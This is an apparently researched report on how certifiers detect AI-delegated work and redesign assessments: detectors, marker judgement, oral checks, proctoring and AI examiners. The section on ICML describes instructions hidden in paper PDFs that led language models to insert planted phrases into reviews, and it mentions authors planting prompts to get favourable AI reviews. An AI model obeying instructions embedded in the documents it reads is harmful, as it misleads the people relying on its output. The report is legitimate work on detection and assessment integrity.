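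| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Bought assignments that markers caught | 58% | 82% |
| Honest assignments that they wrongly suspected | 17% | 13% |
| Suspicions that were correct | 59% | 73% |

The rise in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small fall in false positives could be. The study had no control group, so the practice markers got from judging 20 scripts may have helped as much as the workshop did. Results also varied widely by subject. The two marketing markers went from catching a third of the bought work to catching all of it, with no false positives.

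Markers are far worse at detecting bought work when nobody has warned them. The training study describes two earlier experiments in which the markers did not know the purpose and suspected nothing. One used 26 bought history assignments, and in the other, ten markers graded two bought assignments.

One reason is that markers at work read an essay to judge how well it answers the question, and a bought essay usually answers it well enough. In an experiment, they are trying to work out who wrote it, and they know that some of the essays were bought. They also risk nothing by being wrong, whereas a marker at work who suspects cheating has to build a case, which the researchers say "can be almost impossible" even when the marker is sure. So some of the improvement in these experiments probably comes from markers being more willing to suspect cheating, which catches more cheats but also wrongly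 flags more honest students.

### AI answers in the marking pile

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted 63 answers written by GPT-4 to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). They used 33 fake student accounts and edited the text only to remove reference lists and format the essays. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, flagged only four answers for any reason and mentioned AI in two of those cases, so 94% went undetected. On average, the AI answers scored about half a degree class higher than real students' answers.

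Virtually all of these markers knew that students might use ChatGPT, and their department had advised them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true or that covered material from outside the course. But they had no detection software, and the short answers ran to only 200 words. The experiment is too old to show what AI can do now, but its findings on what busy markers report fit the earlier results with bought essays.

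Training markers to recognize AI text has had worse side effects than training them to recognize bought essays. For the Open University's *Developing robust assessment in the light of Generative AI developments*, 43 markers judged scripts in batches of eight, five by students and three by AI. After a short online course, they caught considerably more of the AI scripts, but they also wrongly suspected many more students and took much longer to mark. *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University*, published by NCFE, the British awarding body that funded the work, explains that the hallmarks of AI they had begun to see everywhere also appeared in students' own answers, especially those of weaker students. The workshop on bought essays may have avoided this problem because it let markers test their hunches on real scripts from their own course.

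Familiarity with the students may also help. In *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025) asked four pairs of markers at two British universities which of 21 business assignments involved ChatGPT. The markers' accuracy ranged from 33% to 86%, and the best pair included a lecturer who taught two of the courses in small groups. The researchers counted "unsure" as wrong, but a pair that was unsure did not accuse anyone. One of the pairs that scored 33% was right about all seven first-year assignments and unsure about the other 14, so it made no false accusations. At the other university, the two pairs made 18 judgements of work that students had written without AI, and in six of them they wrongly called the work AI-assisted.

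Some people are very good at recognising AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five frequent users of AI writing tools judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. By contrast, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes 60 trainee teachers who judged 49.9% of essays correctly, no better than chance. A certifier can't assume that its own markers are good at this, but it can test them on scripts whose origin it knows.

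### AI-text detectors

Most detectors are language models trained on examples of human and AI writing. They give each text a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The developer typically sets the threshold by running the detector on texts known to be human-written and choosing a score that only a few of them, say 1%, exceed.

Detectors work well on the AI model they were trained on but can fail on newer ones. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. They then trained detectors and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on the same model it was tested on typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. One trained only on the same company's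 earlier models still caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These two models differed most from their predecessors in their choice of words.

Adding detectors didn't solve the problem. When the researchers ran 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagged any abstract that at least one of them picked out, they caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of the human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

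In a test on scientific abstracts, the commercial detector Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 written by humans, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. A flag from such a detector is good evidence that AI contributed to the wording, but the absence of a flag means little. However, published abstracts are much more polished than most exam answers, and Pangram's maker retired the tested version within weeks of the test. A certifier therefore needs to check its detector on its own candidates' work, using answers from before 2022 if it has kept any, and repeat the check when new AI models come out.

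Even when a detector correctly flags AI text, the candidate may not have broken the rules. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Two commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the age of the abstract, though neither flagged any of the unedited originals from 2013 to 2015. After the researchers ran the AI versions through software sold to disguise AI text, the detectors flagged fewer than 4%. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing currently carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. Their edits were not especially light, because they told the model to rewrite the prose and not just correct the grammar. But if the certifier allows AI polishing, the case depends on whether the candidate did her own analysis,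 which the detector scores couldn't show.

The percentage that some detectors report doesn't fill this gap. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* describes a test in which Turnitin's score often overstated the AI share of essays that contained little AI text, and consistently understated it in essays that were mostly AI. Short texts also give a detector too little to work with. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) warns that accuracy drops sharply on short responses, which would include most written answers in workplace training.

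A second detector is of limited help. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested 1,000 articles with both Pangram and GPTZero, and the two disagreed on 118. In 108 of those cases, only Pangram detected AI, which could mean that Pangram raised false alarms or that GPTZero missed AI text. Even when two detectors both flag a text as AI, they may be reacting to the same feature of an honest person's style.

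### Earlier work and version histories

A marker can also compare a script with the person's previous work. People have habits of punctuation, sentence length and referencing, and a sudden change in them may indicate a different writer. Awarding bodies already use this method. NCFE's *Use of AI in external controlled assessments where internet is permitted* says an investigation may include other examples of the learner's work.

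Comparing a suspect piece with the person's earlier work fails if the earlier work was also delegated, which becomes more likely every year. To address this, Scotland's exam body now requires pupils to write the first draft of their English portfolio pieces under supervision, so that teachers have a sample to compare with the final version (SQA, 2026). The comparison can also mislead when the writing differs for innocent reasons. Students improve, a lab report doesn't read like a personal essay, and someone who starts using a permitted grammar checker will suddenly stop making her usual mistakes.

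Many word processors keep a version history. A history that shows an essay developing over two weeks, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, is good evidence in a student's favour. A single paste of 2,000 words is a reason to ask about them, but a student who drafted in a different program and copied the text across leaves the same record. A long record of typing doesn't prove authorship either, since it doesn't show where the words came from. Clicks and timings on the platform have similar limits, and agents working in a candidate's own browser leave few reliable traces.

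Version histories are most useful when the certifier has told people in advance to keep them. Otherwise, a missing history proves nothing. Version histories also record a person's working hours and discarded ideas, so a certifier should look at them only when it has a reason to.

### Instructions that only an AI would follow

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, obtained much stronger evidence by planting instructions in documents. Peer review is a certifying task, because the conference relies on each reviewer having judged the paper. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned AI altogether, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Every reviewer under Policy A had either chosen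 it or said that both policies were acceptable.

The organizers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They chose each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, giving over 14 billion possible pairs. A reviewer who gave the file to an AI and pasted in its answer would usually submit both phrases without noticing. An honest reviewer was very unlikely to write the same pair by chance. The organizers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under Policy A. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

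They found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers. The conference deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had to review as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected those 497 papers, around 2% of all submissions.

This is about as strong as evidence of delegation gets, but the tiny error probability accounts only for coincidence. It doesn't rule out, for example, that a colleague wrote the review from the reviewer's account. The penalty also fell on co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. The 795 are surely a minimum, because most models followed the hidden instruction only somewhat more than 80% of the time in the organizers' tests, and the method was public for nearly the whole review period.

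NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid instructions in its papers the same year. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found one because he converts PDFs into Word documents. He assumed that the paper's authors had planted it to get a favourable review, as some authors have done, so he rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection only after finding an instruction in a second paper. The phrases included "The claims of the paper", which many people would write unprompted, so finding a phrase like that in a review is much weaker evidence than finding a random pair.

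Auer also objected that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers. The objection seems weaker where people have chosen a clear rule themselves, as ICML's reviewers had. It is stronger in an exam where candidates may use some AI tools, because a hidden instruction can also catch someone who used AI only to translate the question. Candidates who use screen readers would also need a copy without the hidden instruction.

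### How often a flag is right

Suppose a detector catches 80% of delegated scripts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The chance that a flagged script is delegated also depends on how common delegation is. The table shows the results for 1,000 scripts.

| Share of scripts delegated | Delegated scripts flagged | Honest scripts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 82% |
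| 2% | 16 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | 45% |

If *d* is the share of scripts that are delegated, the share of flags that are right is

0.8*d* / (0.8*d* + 0.02(1 − *d*)).

The detector performs equally well in both rows, but most of the people it flags in the second row are honest. Human markers do worse on the same calculation. After their workshop, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's markers caught 82% of bought work and wrongly suspected 13% of honest work. Their suspicions were right 73% of the time, but only because the researchers had bought 30% of the scripts. If 10% of scripts were delegated, 41% of their suspicions would be right, and if 2% were delegated, only 11% would be right.

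Small error rates also add up for the individual. If this detector's errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 20 assignments has a one in three chance of having at least one flagged (1 − 0.98^20). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same effect in applications written before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely flagged any single essay wrongly, but they wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants, because each applicant had submitted several essays.

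A second piece of evidence can make a weak flag much more useful. With 2% of scripts delegated, the odds that a flagged script is delegated are 16 to 19.6, a probability of 45%. Suppose the certifier then holds an oral check, a short conversation in which the person explains her work. Suppose also that 70% of people who delegated fail it, compared with 10% of honest people. These figures are invented. Failing multiplies the odds by 7, which raises the probability to 85%. Passing divides them by 3, which lowers it to 21%.

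That calculation assumes that the detector and the oral check go wrong for unrelated reasons. If a candidate's second-language English triggers the detector and also makes her hesitate in conversation, her hesitation adds very little evidence to the detector's result.

### Who gets accused wrongly

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts the best-known evidence of bias in detectors, a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They gave seven detectors 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The average fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so these writers would have been less likely to be flagged if they had used AI in this way.

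Those detectors are old and the sample was small. Current commercial detectors make far fewer errors on text that is certainly human, so the 61% figure is out of date, but they still treat writers unevenly. Among the unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 that Karr and colleagues tested, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Some of those theologians may have used AI, but writing with more long and academic words also tended to score higher. The Open University's results suggest that human markers are biased too, and tend to mistake weak students' writing for a machine's.

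An accusation can harm a person who is later cleared. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigating. One final-year nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, and her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. Accused students had to hand over notes and their internet search histories to show that they hadn't used AI. The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

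An investigator may drop a case for lack of proof, so not every dismissed case was a false accusation. But at that scale, a university needs either very good evidence before it opens a case or a much quicker way to close one.

### From a flag to a decision

A certifier with a suspicious result has to decide whether others can still rely on the certificate and whether the person broke a rule. It helps to make these decisions separately. A hospital that doubts a nurse's score can have her take a fresh version of the test under supervision that week. If she passes, the ward staff know she can work out a dose, whoever did the first test. If she fails, she needs teaching and shouldn't give drugs unsupervised until she passes. The hospital can act on either result without accusing her of cheating, and a retest is much faster than a misconduct hearing.

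If the certifier also wants to establish misconduct, it can open an inquiry on the basis of almost anything, such as a detector's flag, a marker's unease, a reference to a book that doesn't exist, or a score far above the person's usual level. It should first look in the file for an innocent explanation, such as permitted software or an adjustment for a disability. NCFE's *The use of AI in internal assessments* tells schools and colleges that AI detectors must never be "the sole method" for identifying misuse.

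The certifier should then tell the person what rule she may have broken and show her all the evidence. For a detector, that means the product, the version, the date, the score and what the certifier knows about its error rates on similar work. The version matters because Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors quickly go out of date. A marker should write down her reasons before she meets the candidate, so that she can't adjust them afterwards. Planted instructions are harder to disclose, and the NeurIPS organizers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss theirs in detail without making them less effective. A certifier may reasonably keep such a method from the public while an exam is running, but it can't fairly punish someone on evidence that she isn't allowed to examine.

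The next step is an oral check. Someone who knows the subject and has read the script asks the candidate to explain her choices, such as why she used one method over another, or what she would change if a figure in the question were different. Questions about exact wording are less useful, because honest writers forget their own sentences within weeks. The candidate should have notice, a copy of her work and any drafts she wants to bring. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith recommend oral checks for suspected contract cheating but worry about how people with English as an additional language will perform. Extra time, written questions or an interpreter can help, unless the certificate is for spoken English.

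A freely made admission can prove a case almost by itself. So can a random pair of planted phrases that turns up in the work, if the rules banned all AI. Otherwise the certifier needs several pieces of evidence that wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason, such as a change in style, an edit history consisting of one paste, and an inability to explain the central argument. A poor oral check isn't enough by itself, since people also fail because they are nervous or have forgotten the material.

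Many professional bodies and universities decide such cases on the balance of probabilities, which means that misconduct must be more likely than not. A flag alone is not enough, even if 82% of flags are right, because that figure describes the whole group of flagged people and depends on a guess about how many people delegate. A body that punished all 98 flagged people would knowingly punish 18 honest ones, with nothing in their cases to distinguish them from the guilty. The decision has to rest on evidence about the individual's own work, and that evidence should be stronger when a finding would do more harm, as when it could end a nurse's or an accountant's career.

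The person who raised the suspicion shouldn't help decide the case, and those who do decide it should give written reasons. On appeal, someone new should be able to review all the evidence, including the reliability of any detector, as well as whether the panel followed its procedure. Deadlines also matter, because someone whose certificate is withheld for six months can lose a job even if she is eventually cleared. For ordinary coursework, NCFE suggests helping the student with her studies before opening a formal case, since a script with the hallmarks of AI may come from misuse or from weak study skills, and she needs that help either way. This is sensible for a first-year essay, but a hospital has to do more than offer study advice to a nurse who may have delegated her test.

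### A losing race, and why it may be worth running

The case for giving up on detection is strong. Each new family of models can defeat last year's detectors, software that disguises AI text defeats current ones, and training markers to compensate leads them to accuse honest people. Jonquil Lowe, an economist who worked on the Open University project, concluded that "trying to detect misuse of generative AI is not effective" and that examiners should design better questions instead. Multiple-choice tests and click-through courses don't produce any prose to examine.

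Detection can be useful without catching everyone. ICML caught 506 people with a method that its organizers called easy to circumvent, which suggests that many people who delegate don't try to hide it. The prospect of being caught may also deter others, though this is still unproven for AI detectors. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith say that copy-and-paste plagiarism has fallen dramatically since the mid-2000s, partly because of text-matching software such as Turnitin's. The comparison is imperfect, because text-matching software shows the marker the copied source, which anyone can check, whereas an AI detector gives only a score.

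Detection is most clearly useful for deciding whom to talk to. In the example of 1,000 scripts, 2% of them delegated, the detector flags about 36, and oral checks with those 36 people would reach 16 of the 20 who delegated. Checking 36 people at random would reach, on average, fewer than one. The 80% detection rate is optimistic for a new model, but even a detector that caught only 20% would flag four of the 20.

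A certifier also needs to ask some people at random to explain their work, because flags alone would miss anyone whose AI evades its detector. Random selection gives honest people much less reason to feel suspected, since anyone may be asked.

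## Rebuilding exams so that the person must be present

Certifiers can use detectors and random oral checks to look for delegation after the work is submitted. They can also redesign the task so that only the person can do it, or so that it no longer matters whether she had help. Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), wants universities to focus on redesign. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025), TEQSA calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". It tells universities to supervise the work directly, permit AI within set limits, or design tasks where AI makes no difference to what students must show. But it adds that permitting any AI usually amounts to permitting it for the whole task. For most certifiers, then, the practical choice is between securing a task and allowing AI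 throughout it.

### Secure tasks and open tasks

The University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* makes this choice a rule for every assessment. Secure assessments are meant to establish what a student has learned. They take place in person under supervision, and the examiner decides which tools the student may use. Open assessments are meant to help students learn, and teachers cannot ban or restrict AI in them.

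A secure assessment may still include AI. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of an architecture student who meets a mock client. Architects already use image generators to develop ideas, and an examiner in the room can see how the student uses them. Nobody observes this in an unsupervised project, and if an agent can do all of the work, the mark isn't even evidence that the student is good at directing AI.

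The University of Sydney used to rely on prohibiting AI. It ran about 30,000 assessments in 2024, and its *TL;DR* estimates that only 15% of them were secure. Staff prohibited AI in about three-quarters of the assessments that were unsecured or whose security nobody had considered. In early 2025 the university reversed its default and let students use AI in unsupervised work unless a teacher prohibited it. It planned to remove that exception later that year.

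Opening a task can make it fairer as well as more honest. Disabled students used to have to apply for extra time on timed online quizzes. Browser plug-ins can now answer these quizzes quickly, so the time limit has little value. The university suggests leaving the quiz open for a week and allowing several attempts, which means most students need no adjustment.

### Why "AI for outlining only" fails

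Many institutions have tried "traffic light" schemes as a compromise, marking each assignment red for no AI, amber for certain uses or green for any use. A typical amber rule allows AI for outlining only.

Suppose a student at home asks a chatbot for an outline, as the rule permits. She can then have it write the essay by typing one more sentence. A classmate stops at the outline and writes the essay without the chatbot. The marker can't tell from either essay where the AI's part ended, so the rule adds several hours of work only for the classmate who follows it.

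Corbin, Dawson and Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* that such schemes fail because they communicate rules without changing the task. They call these schemes "discursive", a term that, according to a summary by Duke Kunshan University, covers any change whose success depends entirely on students knowing, understanding and voluntarily following the instructions. Times Higher Education's *Universities’ AI safeguards promote ‘enforcement illusion’* lists some structural changes that could replace them, such as supervised essay writing, random questions in an oral assessment, or a tutor's sign-off on lab work.

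Corbin and colleagues also suggest marking the process instead of the final product, and making later assignments build on earlier ones. Both help only if somebody watches some of the process, because an agent can produce plausible drafts and can build on a student's earlier assignments if it has them.

Even an unenforceable ban keeps out some agents, as Xu and Malkin's survey experiment showed. The University of Sydney therefore goes slightly too far in saying that any unenforceable restriction damages an assessment's validity. But an employer looking at a certificate can't tell which candidates obeyed the ban, so the ban gives her no reason to trust the certificate.

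### Securing a few points

Securing every assignment would be expensive and intrusive, and a qualification can be trustworthy without it. An employer relies on an engineering degree as a whole rather than on the mark for one second-year report. The University of Sydney describes a science programme in which students develop laboratory skills in several unsupervised courses and then demonstrate them in a final research project, with an oral exam and supervised skills tests. A student who had an agent do the earlier work would reach the final project without the skills they need to demonstrate.

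TEQSA describes three ways to place the secure points. A university can plan them across a whole degree. This needs the fewest supervised tasks but a lot of coordination, and it works best where most students take the same courses, as in medicine. A university can instead put at least one secure point in every course, which is quicker to introduce but relies on dozens of teachers knowing how to secure an exam. Or it can secure groups of related courses, such as a major or a year, but this risks leaving a gap that nobody notices.

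Whichever approach an institution chooses, it must require students to pass the secure tasks. Suppose a supervised exam counts for 30% of a course, unsupervised coursework counts for the rest, and the pass mark is 50%. If an agent scores 90% on the coursework, the student has 63 marks out of 100 and passes even with a zero on the exam. If the exam counts for 60% instead, the coursework earns 36 marks, and the student still needs only 14 of the exam's 60 marks, or 23%. Under TEQSA's course-by-course approach, students must pass a course's secure task to pass the course.

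A hospital could do the same with drug calculations by leaving its practice quizzes open all year and supervising a single short test. The drawback is that certification then depends entirely on that test. A nurse who fails after sleeping badly needs another chance soon, and the questions have to cover every kind of calculation the certificate is meant to certify.

### Written exams in a room

In a supervised written exam, an invigilator checks each person's identity and watches them work, which proves that they produced the answers themselves, in the time allowed and with the permitted tools. One invigilator can watch more people at once than in any other secure form of assessment.

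The main weakness of in-person exams used to be that candidates could check a phone in the toilet. The University of Sydney now lists smart glasses, rings and earpieces among the devices that supervisors must be able to control. Cheating rings also steal the questions. Steve Addicott of the test-security firm Caveon, quoted in Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility*, says they use hidden high-definition cameras to photograph exams in test centres as well as online.

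The format also limits what an examiner can test. A two-hour closed-book exam can test drug calculations or contract law, but not whether someone can carry a project through months of setbacks. TEQSA warns universities against relying so heavily on exams that they stop assessing complex abilities.

In-person exams need rooms, invigilators and a timetable. Sydney ran about 1,900 formal exams in 2024, with more than 220,000 individual sittings. Disabled candidates may get extra time, breaks, a separate room or a scribe, which someone has to arrange in advance. Anxious candidates have only one day to perform, and those who live far away have to travel.

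Universities have been accepting these drawbacks in 2026. Constantin reports that Princeton dropped an honour code more than a century old and that the University of Chicago's law school banned phones and laptops from first-year classes. Brown's economics exam ended with an in-person final for the same reason. In October, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called online exams "a waste of time" (Cawley, 2026, *'Online exams are now a waste of time'*). These examples don't show how common such changes are, but they all reflect less trust in unwatched work.

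### Watching candidates at home

In remote proctoring, a person or a program watches the candidate through her webcam and usually records her screen. This shows that someone who looks like the candidate sat at the computer and did nothing suspicious on camera. It doesn't detect a phone propped behind the screen, even when combined with a lockdown browser.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide according to The Accountant, has largely given up on remote exams. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* announced that from March 2026 its scheduled exams would take place in centres, except in countries that have none. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating methods had outpaced the safeguards and brought the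 system to a "tipping point". According to Starling Insights, a student told the Financial Times that a friend had simply photographed the questions and given them to a chatbot. Starling Insights also reports that Brand admitted people cheat in person too.

The Law School Admission Council, which runs the main US law school admission test (the LSAT), made the same decision a month before ACCA's change took effect. Krinsky announced in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that almost everyone would sit the test in a centre from August 2026. The decision followed a cheating scandal in mainland China, according to the ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*.

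Remote candidates made up about 40% of LSAT takers but more than half of those whose scores the council held back for investigation, so they were at least one and a half times as likely as candidates in centres to have a score held. They may have cheated more, or webcam recordings may produce more false alarms. Even if false alarms explain the difference, they give an honest candidate waiting to apply to law school a good reason to prefer a test centre. Krinsky adds that remote candidates had most of the technical problems that stopped people finishing, but that test centres are "not a panacea".

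The two bodies treat people who can't easily reach a centre differently. Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that the LSAT allows remote testing for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours away, and for those with approved medical accommodations that a centre can't provide. A live human proctor watches remote test-takers. ACCA's page offers disabled candidates support inside its centres and mentions no remote option, although Kingsley Napley lists medical need as an exception. The LSAT's policy is the better model, because some people can't leave home however well a centre is equipped. It still requires a candidate who lives two and a half hours away to make a five-hour round trip, which she didn't have to do in 2025.

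Remote proctoring also burdens the candidates it was supposed to help. They need a quiet room, a good connection and a willingness to let strangers see where they live. GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* cites a 2022 study by Yoder-Himes and colleagues, which found that one automated system flagged students with darker skin more often. It also cites *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University*, in which a federal judge ruled that same year that the public university had violated a student's constitutional rights by having him scan his bedroom before a test. Software may also flag candidates who have a tic or read questions aloud. As a certifier, the University of Sydney found proctoring "difficult and costly" and expects wearable AI to make it nearly impossible to future-proof.

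The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk, which allows their use but brings duties such as managing risks, keeping logs and having a human oversee the system. Since February 2025 the Act has also prohibited emotion recognition in education, as Constantin notes, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes. A university in the EU therefore can't use a product marketed as able to infer guilt from a nervous face. The rules apply only to AI, so they don't cover an ordinary video call with a human invigilator, though data-protection law still covers the recording.

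### Watching people work

When a certificate covers a practical skill, the assessor can watch the candidate perform it. For example, a nurse can read a real drug chart, work out the dose and draw it up in front of a senior colleague. An agent in a browser can't draw up the dose. The demonstration also proves more than a written answer can, because the nurse has to find the right line on the chart and notice if the syringe is the wrong size.

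The weak point of direct observation is the assessor. A supervisor who likes a nurse, or is short of staff, may pass her after a glance, which makes the record of the observation a false certificate. A single observation also covers only the situation that arose. A second assessor and a short list of required steps reduce both problems.

Observation takes skilled staff away from other work, but it can happen during a shift or a placement, so candidates who live far away may not have to travel. Disabled candidates can often use the equipment they use at work, which is fairer than banning it, as an exam hall might. Anxious candidates may find being observed harder than a written test, especially if a patient is present.

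### Conversations after every assignment

An oral check proves that the person can explain and defend the work now, but not that she produced it. That may not matter if the certificate is meant to certify understanding, because someone who can answer unexpected questions about an analysis understands it, whoever wrote the first draft. An oral check is weak evidence, though, when the certificate is meant to certify the ability to write.

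*How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes how Christian Kästner rebuilt his course around such checks. The course, Machine Learning in Production at Carnegie Mellon University, covers building dependable software around AI models and has 100 to 170 students. By 2026, AI agents could do all of its assignments. Kästner kept almost all of the learning goals, such as weighing engineering trade-offs and anticipating risks, but stopped using homework to test whether students had reached them.

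Students may now use AI without acknowledging it for everything except written and oral exams. Assignments used to include written reflections on what had been difficult or how the team could work better. Kästner dropped these because he couldn't find a way to explain what a good answer needed without also telling a language model how to write one. Students still submit reports describing their solutions, but he doesn't mind if AI writes them, since they only help the teaching assistants navigate the code.

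After each assignment, every student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant. Students see sample questions beforehand and can prepare answers with AI, but the teaching assistant also asks follow-up questions. The conversation is pass or fail and counts for 20% of the assignment's points. Quite a few students fail the first time, but they can try again without losing marks.

With 150 students, each round takes 37.5 hours. The course has one assistant for every 20 students, so each assistant spends about five hours per round. This would be much harder in a course without assistants. Linn (2026) gave every exam himself, at about six a day, as he describes in *What I Learned from Giving 71 Oral Exams in 12 Days*.

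Kästner acknowledges that AI has pushed him towards exams, although research on learning favours frequent, low-stakes work with feedback over a few big exams. He used to let students correct and resubmit some assignments to regain all the points they had lost. Some began submitting AI output without thinking and looked only at the problems the graders found, so he now deducts 10% for resubmissions. Groups also hand their in-class discussion questions to a model. Paper answers could prevent this, but he decided against them because they would delay feedback and add stress.

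He accepts that some students will pass without learning much. He contrasts this with the system he studied under in Germany, where a single final exam often decided the whole grade and between 50 and 80% of students failed or dropped out. Letting some students pass without learning much is a reasonable choice for a university course, whose main purpose is teaching, but would be a poor one for a licence. Since the conversation is worth only a fifth of the points, a student who never passes it can still earn the rest with an agent's work, unless the exams prevent it. A certifier that borrows this design should require candidates to pass the conversation.

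Kästner acknowledges that students with anxiety find the conversations demanding, but points out that written exams are demanding too and that formal disability accommodations apply to both. His oral checks also test one of the course's learning goals, explaining technical work. A certifier whose certificate has nothing to do with speaking can't make that argument, and should offer candidates who stammer another way to show what they know.

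### An AI examiner

If oral checks are hard to run mainly because they take so much of an examiner's time, AI might reduce that time. Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's Stern School of Business, described his AI-run oral exam as "fighting fire with fire" (Fortune, 2026). *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports on its use as the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

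A voice agent asks each student about her own project and then about a business case from the course, following up on her answers. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the first term and 30 in the second. Three language models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then score the transcript separately and revise their scores after reading each other's reasons. One of the three writes the final grade.

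| Cost per student | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI grading, autumn 2025 | $0.29 |
| AI grading, spring 2026 | $0.96 |
| 30-minute exam with the voice service at full price | about $3.40 |
| Two human graders for 25 minutes at $25 an hour | about $21 |

The two low figures exclude the $99 monthly voice subscription that covered all the speaking time, so $3.40 is the better figure for planning. Writing a new exam took another four to eight hours.

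The published agreement figures are high, but they only compare the AI graders with each other. In spring, all three gave the same score on 49% of the criteria before reading each other's reasons and on 86% afterwards. The researchers can't rule out that some of that rise came from models copying a shared mistake.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos report no figure for agreement with human graders. The instructor and a teaching assistant graded all 36 of the autumn exams, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, Google's Gemini. After reading the evidence that the stricter models had cited, he accepted most of their lower scores. Because he had read the models' reasons before changing his mind, his revised judgment isn't an independent check on them, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos say they haven't shown that the grades are valid. A blind comparison with expert graders would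 be the obvious next experiment.

Some faults appeared only once the agent was in use. It was told to choose one of eight business cases at random, but it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, which would have let early candidates tip off later ones. The researchers now use ordinary code to draw the case. The agent also interrupted students who paused to think, even after the researchers had raised its limit on silence from 5 to 15 seconds.

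Among students who answered a survey, 83% in the first term and 63% in the second found the exam more stressful than a written one. About two-thirds or more in each term thought it tested their real understanding. Some students with anxiety accommodations found the machine less stressful than typical exams. An international student said the hard part was putting thoughts into English under pressure. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want such exams to have adjustable pacing, a practice run and a text version before anyone uses them more widely.

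For a certifier, the largest weakness is that students took the exam at home. They had to film themselves, but the researchers concede that a fluent student could repeat answers from a second AI through a headset without being detected. The University of Sydney already lists online oral exams among the tasks that AI can complete. An AI examiner at home is therefore better than an unsupervised essay, but it isn't a secure assessment. It could be secure in a room with an invigilator, and a single invigilator could watch many candidates in separate booths. The EU's AI Act classes AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk, so a European university would also have duties over the grading. The tool has still spread quickly. NYU Stern's *Viva* has been used by more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities, and instructors review every grade it proposes.

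### Checking a sample

A certifier that can't talk to everyone about everything can talk to some people at random. Suppose 200 students each submit eight pieces of work, the certifier checks 10% of the 1,600 submissions, and a check exposes delegation 80% of the time. Each delegated piece then carries an 8% risk (0.1 × 0.8). A student who delegates all eight is caught at least once with probability

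1 − 0.92^8,

or about 49%. At 15 minutes each, the 160 checks take 40 hours, whereas checking every submission would take 400.

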